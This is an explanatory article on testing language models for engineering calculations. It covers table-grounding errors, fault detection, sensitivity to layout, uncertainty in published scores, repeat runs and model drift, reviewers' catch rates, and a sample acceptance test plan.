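On the Wikipedia tables, 47% of Qwen3-8B's replies with a referencing error still ended in the right answer. This can happen when a question asks only for the largest value and the model misreads one of the others. A test that grades only final answers therefore misses many of these errors, which could matter if someone reuses the intermediate figures.

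Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, misquote or invent anything lowered its rate of referencing errors only from 14.0% to 12.5%. Training on table questions raised one model's accuracy from 43% to 76%, but its rate of referencing errors also rose slightly, from 17.6% to 19.3%.

Checking each part of a reply with a second model, and regenerating any part that contained an error, worked better. The largest gain in accuracy was 12 points, for Distill-Qwen-7B. But the checking model in that experiment was given the right answers, which it wouldn't have in ordinary use, so Yang and colleagues trained a small model to check without them. With this checker, Distill-Qwen-7B's error rate on the Wikipedia tables fell from 46.0% to 30.6%, and its accuracy rose from 49.5% to 54.0%. Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 14.0% to 10.1%, and its accuracy rose by about one point.

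All of these models are small or dated, and the data-sheet results suggest that leading models rarely misread a single value. Long lists are harder, and the tester can look for omissions by asking the model for the row numbers it used and comparing them with the rows the question requires.

### A wrong unit and a missing reading

Everything so far assumes that the table itself is right. Suppose instead that a contractor load-tests six identical beams, each with a sensor that records the sag at mid-span. The beams pass if their average sag is no more than 12.0 mm. (The readings are invented.)

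| Beam | Recorded sag (mm) | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 | |
| 2 | 11.9 | |
| 3 | 1.31 | The sensor was set to centimetres, so the sag was 13.1 mm |
| 4 | 12.2 | |
| 5 | – | No reading |
| 6 | 11.3 | |

Anyone who looks at the column will notice that beams 3 and 5 need attention. The verdict depends on what happens next.

| Treatment | Calculation | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1.31 and treat the blank as zero | 49.11 / 6 | 8.19 mm | Pass |
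| Keep 1.31 and skip the blank | 49.11 / 5 | 9.82 mm | Pass |
| Correct beam 3 and drop beam 5 | 60.9 / 5 | 12.18 mm | Fail |
| Drop both beams | 47.8 / 4 | 11.95 mm | Pass |

Dropping both faulty entries discards the beam that sagged most and turns a fail into a pass, even though it looks cautious. Correcting beam 3 is right here because the sensor's setting is on record. Without that record, 1.31 might just as well come from a loose sensor, and multiplying it by ten would be a guess. The tester can pose the problem twice, with and without the record. The model should correct the value when it has the record, and otherwise drop the value and warn that the verdict is unreliable.

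The reading for beam 5 cannot be recovered from the table. Filling the gap with the average of the others would leave the result at 12.18 mm and make it look as if six beams had been measured. It is more informative to work out which readings would change the verdict. Six beams can sag up to 72.0 mm in total and still pass, and the five known ones sag 60.9 mm, so the verdict would change only if beam 5 had sagged 11.1 mm or less, which is less than any of the others. A good reply would report a fail, mention both faults and add this condition.

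### Finding faults and dealing with them

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the two steps separately. It used tables from an earlier benchmark, RADAR, with five kinds of deliberately introduced error: missing values, bad values, outliers, inconsistent formats and logical contradictions. For 154 of the benchmark's problems, reviewers identified every faulty row that could affect the answer. They marked each row for correction if the table contained enough evidence to recover the true value, and for removal otherwise.

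In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved the faulty rows around without changing their contents or the right answer. A model succeeded only if it reported every faulty row. The table shows the success rates when the models read the test tables directly, without running code.

| Model | Faulty rows near the top | Near the bottom | Close together | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% | 72.3% | 56.1% |
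| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 46.3% |

All three models found the faults more often when they were near the bottom of the table or close together. When the models could inspect the tables with Python, the differences shrank to between two and seven points and could be due to chance. A tester who always plants the error in the last few rows will probably overestimate a model that reads tables directly.

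Shuffling the rows can also improve the search. When Qwen Plus checked five shuffled copies of each table and pooled its findings, it found every relevant fault in 78.7% of the tables, compared with 58.9% for five checks in the original order. This measure ignores false alarms, though. Of 13 tables with no relevant fault, 10 had at least one row wrongly included in the pooled findings when the rows were shuffled, compared with 8 in the original order.

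In the second experiment, the models answered the questions from the original table, a copy with every relevant error marked, or a copy that the reviewers had repaired. These are the results with Python.

| Model | Original | Errors marked | Repaired | Gain from repair over marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% | 41.6 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% | 59.1 points |
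| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% | 39.0 points |

The models could do the calculations almost perfectly once someone had repaired the table. Marking the errors helped much less, and its effect could be due to chance. The instructions for the marked tables included the same rule the reviewers followed, which was to correct a value where the table supports a correction and otherwise exclude the row. The models therefore mainly had trouble applying the rule, for example working out the true value.

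Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the gap. The error marker added text around each faulty number, and the model's code had to remove that text before calculating. Some repairs also depend on judgement, so a model that reasonably dropped a row the reviewers had corrected would get a different answer and be marked wrong. Neither seems likely to account for a gap of 39 points or more, but a tester can reduce both effects by marking errors in a separate column and stating in the question how to handle doubtful cases.

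Without Python, accuracy was only 29% to 68%, even on the repaired tables. A grounding test on long tables should therefore let the model calculate in code, or it will mostly measure arithmetic skill.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the shuffled checks with detailed instructions on when to correct, drop or leave a value. This raised the accuracy of five models on the benchmark's 313 problems by 3.8 to 18.5 points, and the gain was too large to be chance for four of them. Qwen Plus still reached only 64.9%. It gave wrong answers for 39 of the 111 reviewed tables in which it had found every relevant fault.

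### Decisions that change when the table is rewritten

The order of the rows affected which errors the models found, and it can also affect a decision based on a table with no errors. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) sent the same requests to seven models in several equivalent forms. Three were ordinary language models and four were decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and write no text. The tasks were to classify a row of data, judge whether a table supports a claim, and pick out anomalous samples.

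Some of the 21 kinds of rewrite changed the wording of the question or the names of the options. Others changed only the layout of the input table, for example by reordering the columns or writing each row as a list. The table shows the share of decisions that changed under at least one layout rewrite.

| Model | Type | Classes | Claims | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 33.8% | 19.3% | 21.1% |
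| Clef | Decision | 31.7% | 23.0% | 25.8% |
| Kev-27B | Decision | 32.2% | 18.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 39.6% | 38.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 42.8% | 60.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Language | 31.8% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Language | 35.5% | 33.7% | 53.4% |

Some of these changes would have happened without any rewriting. GPT-6 Luna changed about 13% of its decisions when it received an identical request again, so random variation may explain much of its high figures. GPT-6 Luna Decisions never changed a decision when the request stayed the same, so the layout alone accounts for its 39.6%.

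Overall scores hardly reveal the problem. Shuffling the columns changed 15.6% of Kev-27B's classifications, but its score only moved from 55.2 to 54.8, because about as many decisions became right as became wrong. This may not matter to someone who wants to know how many of 1,000 parts are faulty, but it matters a great deal to the engineer responsible for one of them, because the verdict on that part could depend on the order in which a colleague exported the columns.

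Low confidence was a good warning that a decision model's classification might change with the table's layout. Among the quarter of classifications to which each model gave the highest probability, between 0.9% and 3.1% changed. The ordinary language models' stated confidence was much less useful, since more than 22% of their most confident classifications changed. On classes and anomalies, however, 17% to 23% of the decision models' answers were wrong under every layout, and rewriting the table can't expose those errors.

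An engineering firm could run a similar test by sending the model each table twice in its usual form and then in several other layouts. The share of decisions that change between the two identical copies is the baseline for comparing the other layouts. The firm should also test unit conversions, which Zhang, Ye and Zha did not, since a column in millimetres and the same column converted to metres ought to lead to the same decision.

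The beam test would be demanding because its average of 12.18 mm is so close to the 12.0 mm limit. If the model writes code to compute the average and compare it with the limit, row order can't affect that calculation. Row order could still affect whether the model detects that beam 3's value is in the wrong unit, so the test should include versions with beam 3 at the top, in the middle and at the bottom.

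## Turning scores into a decision about use

Suppose a supplier reports that a model gets 94% of engineering calculations right. Before relying on that figure, a firm needs to know how the supplier measured it and how far it could be off by chance. The firm then has to work out how many wrong answers would get past its own checks and what harm they could do.

### What to ask about a published score

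| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What is the denominator? | A "hallucination rate" of 51% may leave out all the questions that the model answered correctly |
| Which model version and effort setting? | The firm may use a cheaper setting or a later version |
| Could the model use tools? | A score achieved with a code tool doesn't apply to a model without one |
| How many problems and runs? | A single run on 25 problems leaves a wide margin of error |
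| Who graded the answers? | Developers choose how to present their own results, and a model judge may grade the same reply differently next time |
| How close are the problems to the intended work? | A model that solves textbook beams may fail on a real job with missing data |

The setup alone can change a score greatly. Forlini reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, with the test's standard harness (the set of tools a model can use to complete tasks) and 99.9% with a particularly powerful one. An engineer who types questions into a chat window has neither of these harnesses.

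The grader also adds noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model judge graded the same replies twice. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of prompts. A total from such a judge may be fine for comparing models, but a tester who wants to learn from individual failures needs a more consistent grader. For numerical answers, software can apply the same tolerance every time.

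### Launch scores that changed within a day

OpenAI announced Astra on September 3, 2026, and changed several figures over the next day, including the model's hallucination rate. Forlini compared archived copies of the page.

| Score | First version | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
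| Astra, hardest FrontierMath problems | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, same problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's mathematics score stayed the same, but its lead over Fable 5.1 went from 10 points to 20 and then to 15. Some other changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. That could explain a shift of two or three points, but probably not a shift of ten.

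The announcement also states that scores are the maximum at any effort setting, so customers who use a lower setting should expect worse performance. OpenAI considered withdrawing a revised score for GPT-5.6 Sol because it came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. A firm that relies on a launch score should save a dated copy of the page, and shouldn't choose between models based on a difference of a few points.

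### How far a score can be off by chance

A firm that tries a model on 25 of its own problems and gets 23 right answers has measured an accuracy of 92%. With 25 other problems of the same kind, it might have got 21 or 25. The usual formula for the margin of error is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the measured accuracy and n the number of problems. Here it gives a range of 81% to 103%, which is impossible. For 25 right answers out of 25, it gives exactly 100% with no margin at all.

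Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% ranges contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian ranges or the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

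with z = 1.96 for a 95% range. Free statistical software computes it in one line. The table shows how the range shrinks as a test with 92% right answers gets larger.

| Right answers | 95% range for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 23 of 25 | 75% to 98% |
| 92 of 100 | 85% to 96% |
| 368 of 400 | 89% to 94% |

Halving the range takes about four times as many problems.

A model that makes no errors on a test may still make some in use. If its true error rate is e, the chance of 100 right answers in a row is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when e is about 3%, so a perfect score on 100 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

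These ranges assume that the problems are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged testers to publish margins of error and to widen them when questions come in related groups. *evalci* (2026) cites that work for the finding that the correct margin can be more than three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Suppose 100 problems consist of 20 beams with five loads each, and the model gets either all five right or all five wrong for each beam. Then 90 right answers amount to 18 right beams out of 20, and the range is 70% to 97% instead of 83% to 94%.

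When two models answer the same problems, only the problems that one solves and the other misses help show which is better. Suppose one model solves 92 of 100 problems and the other solves 88, with seven solved only by the first and three only by the second. Two equally good models that differed on ten problems would split them at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

### Repeat runs

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Running the same 25 questions ten times gives a better estimate of accuracy on those 25 but does little to improve the estimate for the wider set, which requires more questions.

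Repeat runs are essential because the same model can give different answers to the same question. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of one 95-task test of AI agents produced scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4%. Publishing only the best run would therefore have overstated the average by about seven points. Some of the variation came from the model judge, which rewrote its grading criteria for every run. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that the scores of different models overlapped so much over 30 runs that comparing a single run of each could reverse their order. Three runs per model, as Düzkar used on ThermoQA, are a sensible minimum for comparing models.

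Repeating questions also shows which ones a model answers inconsistently. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 multiple-choice mechanics questions 100 times each. It got 11 questions right every time and three right 98 times. It never got another three right, and on two of these it chose the same wrong answer all 100 times, so repetition can't replace reference answers.

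A few runs can easily miss an occasional failure. If a model gets a problem wrong 10% of the time, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one wrong answer, and it takes 22 runs to raise that to 90%.

### Retests after updates

A test result also goes out of date when the provider changes the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model behind a name. It cites a study that found large changes in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics and code between March and June 2023, although OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that a firm's compliance documents may then describe a different model from the one it uses.

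Retesting only how well a model solves problems isn't enough. In Yang and Wang's retest, Opus 5 solved almost as many sound problems but rejected far fewer flawed ones. A single changed result proves little, though. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the service changed without notice, but ordinary variation between replies could also explain the failure.

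*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of problems and a fresh set, and counting how often the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to an abstention. The count needs a baseline because outcomes can also change between runs of the same version. Suppose the old version, run twice on 200 problems, gives a different type of outcome on 8 of them, and the new version differs from the old on 30. Chance would account for about 8 of those 30 changes, so the update probably caused most of the rest. The tester also has to grade the answers again, because the count misses cases where the model still answers but gives a different number.

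### From accuracy to undetected errors

At 94% accuracy, 1,000 calculations contain about 60 errors. If a check catches 70% of them, 18 remain. A 70% catch rate is fairly optimistic for one person. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that people inspecting spreadsheets caught 60% of errors on average across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives rates of 40–60% for individuals inspecting software and 70–80% for groups.

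Automatic checks vary even more. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program that tested research claims against explicit rules caught all 553 planted faults in recorded evidence, while a model judge with the same evidence caught 61.8%. Giving the judge a calculator didn't help. The program can only catch faults that break one of its rules, so it is better suited to checking things like units and energy balances than the choice of formula.

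The weakest check is to see whether the software runs. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) had models write simulations of mechanical systems. On average across the eight best open-weight models, 9.9% of tasks visibly failed, while 17.1% produced simulations that ran but contained physical errors. An engineer who trusted every simulation that ran would have caught only 37% of the failures.

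| Check | Errors caught | Errors left of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation runs | 37% | 38 |
| One person inspecting a spreadsheet | 60% | 24 |
| A model judge with recorded evidence | 62% | 23 |
| A group inspecting software | 70% to 80% | 12 to 18 |

The table assumes that the model's errors are as easy to find as the ones in each experiment, but they may be harder. In a test Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of the developers found the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5's detection rate for errors planted in scientific papers ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the type of error. If a model mostly makes errors that are hard to see, such as leaving out a load, far more than 18 errors could remain.

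A second check that also caught 70% would reduce the 18 errors to about 5, but only if it did not tend to miss the same errors as the first. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* therefore advises checkers on major road structures not to use the same language model as the designer, or any tool built on it.

### Long chains of steps

Errors accumulate over the steps of a calculation. If each of 60 steps is right 99% of the time, the probability that all of them are right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. For a 95% chance that all 60 are right, each step would have to be right 99.91% of the time.

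This formula assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the result wrong. Errors often cluster, because a model that misunderstands a problem will get many of its steps wrong. Take 100 calculations of 60 steps each, with 60 wrong steps in total. If the errors are independent, about 45 calculations contain at least one. If each faulty calculation contains six errors, only 10 calculations are faulty. Errors can also cancel out, and a model may correct an earlier mistake. A firm should therefore measure how often whole calculations are right and use the formula only as a warning about long ones.

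People make more errors than one might expect. Across 14 laboratory studies, Panko reports that people building spreadsheets made an error in 3.9% of cells. On the same assumptions, only 9% of 60-cell chains would be free of errors. Intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in use found errors in 94%. A firm that rejects a model for getting 6% of calculations wrong should find out how often its own unchecked calculations are wrong.

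### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, c the share of errors that a check catches, K the cost of the check and L the loss from an undetected error. Checking pays on average if

$$(1-p)\,c\,L > K$$

Suppose a check costs 100 and an undetected error costs 50,000. If the check catches every error, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 100/50,000, or 0.2%, so the firm should check every answer unless it is more than 99.8% likely to be right. If the check catches 70% of errors, that threshold falls only to 99.7%. At this lower catch rate, checking an answer from the model with 94% accuracy costs 100 and prevents an average loss of 2,100.

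It is hard to prove that a model is good enough to use without the check. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.2%, a tester needs about 1,500 problems without an error. With a perfect score on 100 problems, the tester can show only that the rate is below about 3%.

The result depends heavily on the loss from an error. A wrongly calculated deflection costs nothing if the beam has a wide margin. If only one error in 20 affects a design, the average loss per error is 2,500, and a perfect check is worth its cost only when the chance that the answer is right is below 96%. It therefore makes sense to start by checking calculations whose results are close to a limit.

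Averaging also makes 1,000 small losses equivalent to one collapse, which few engineers would accept. *Optimization of Structural Design Checking*, a study from before language models, found that thorough self-checking and an overview check were the best strategy unless failure would be catastrophic, in which case an independent check was also necessary. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we’re learning from CROSS*, about a scheme for reporting safety problems, describes a floor slab built with less than half the reinforcement it needed. The slab cracked and needed major strengthening, and nobody had checked the analysis with a basic hand calculation.

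### How well people catch a model's errors

Deutsch and Oca tested human review by showing 38 engineering students at one university four solutions by GPT-5.1, each a multiple-choice answer with a short explanation. The students accepted or rejected each solution and rated their confidence on a three-point scale.

| Solution | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, mechanics | 2 | 36 |
| Wrong, electricity and magnetism | 4 | 34 |
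| Right, mechanics | 34 | 4 |
| Right, electricity and magnetism | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 cases (7.9%) and rejected right ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). (These counts contradict a sentence in the paper that describes the students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones.) The students mostly gave the highest confidence rating whether or not they were right, so confidence was a poor guide to which reviews to trust.

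Students who used AI more often tended to judge fewer solutions correctly (a correlation of −0.36). The score counts both accepting a wrong solution and rejecting a right one as mistakes, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right solutions, so the correlation doesn't show that heavy users are more likely to accept wrong solutions. The survey also included only two wrong solutions, so the 7.9% rate of accepting them is a weak basis for predicting how often students would accept other errors.

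The false rejections would matter more in an office than in the survey, where half of the solutions were wrong. Suppose an office checks 1,000 calculations, 60 of which are wrong. At the students' rates, reviewers would catch 55 of the errors but also reject about 198 correct calculations, so only about one rejection in five would be justified.

The survey probably overestimates how many errors people catch in ordinary work, because the students knew their task was to judge the solutions. People who have come to trust a system seem to do much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced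 radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones. A model that is right 94% of the time would build trust in much the same way.

Other professionals show a similar tendency. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from a person or from AI. The more than 1,300 teachers were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if it carried the AI label, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

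There seems to be no published experiment in which practising engineers judge calculations written by a language model. The nearest evidence is much older. In *Human error in structural reliability IV*, Stewart and Melchers (1985) planted errors in wind-load calculations for a low building and had practising structural engineers check them. They concluded that existing models of checking, which related success to the size of the error and the time spent, were too simple. In *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014) used a computer simulation of structural design to estimate that self-checking raised the share of error-free designs from 78% to 85%, and that a supervisor's check then raised it to 89%. Each check reduced the number of faulty designs by only about 30%, but the error rates in the simulation were partly guesses.

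Surveys can't show how many AI errors engineers catch when they check results. In Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), 89% of engineers said they verified every AI result, but that figure only shows how many believe they check.

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in calculations they are due to review, with their general consent, and removing any they miss. It seems wise for reviewers to make a rough estimate before they look at the model's answer. A second model's agreement shouldn't reassure them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams gave up a correct answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on a wrong one.

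### A local test plan

Suppose a firm wants to use a model for floor-beam calculations and will accept errors in at most 1% of the calculations it sends out. If its reviewers catch 70% of errors, the model can be wrong on up to 3.3% of them before review. The table gives one possible plan.

| Part of the test | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sound problems from recent jobs, run once | 300 | At most 4 wrong answers |
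| Flawed twins, each with its sound version | 60 pairs | No flaw missed, at most 3 false alarms |
| Repeats of typical problems | 50 problems, 10 runs each | No problem with more than one wrong answer |
| Errors planted for the reviewers | 50 | At least 41 caught |

A model with an error rate of 3.3% would pass, by making four or fewer errors in 300 problems, only about 3% of the time. A model with an error rate of 1% would pass about 80% of the time. Catching the flaw in all 60 flawed twins would show that the model misses fewer than about 5% of similar flaws. If reviewers catch 41 of 50 planted errors, that is good evidence that their true catch rate is at least 70%, which the rest of the plan relies on.

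The firm has to fix the pass marks before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to adjust the prompt and retest until the model passes. With ten tries on fresh problems, the model at the 3.3% limit would have about a 24% chance of passing at least once. If the firm wants to improve the prompt, it should use separate practice problems and keep the 300 for the final test.

The problems should come from as many different jobs as possible, including the awkward ones. The model should have the same prompt, tools and effort setting as in daily use. Writing the test takes less work than it used to. Yang and Wang had an AI coding assistant help write their problem generators, then reviewed the generators themselves.

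An engineer should read every failure and a random sample of the passes before counting them. In the test of mechanical simulations, the best proprietary model's results exposed about as many human errors in the tasks and reference solutions as the model made on the easier levels.

The firm should save every reply with the date, the exact model name and the settings. It should repeat the full test whenever the provider announces a new version or the firm changes its prompt, using the old problems to look for changes and new ones to guard against memorised answers. The Institution of Structural Engineers suggests reviewing AI risks at planned intervals, perhaps quarterly or yearly. A hosted model can change without notice, so a monthly run of 30 sound and 30 flawed problems would also be useful. If the model makes clearly more errors in that run than before, engineers should go back to doing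 the calculations themselves until it passes the full test again.
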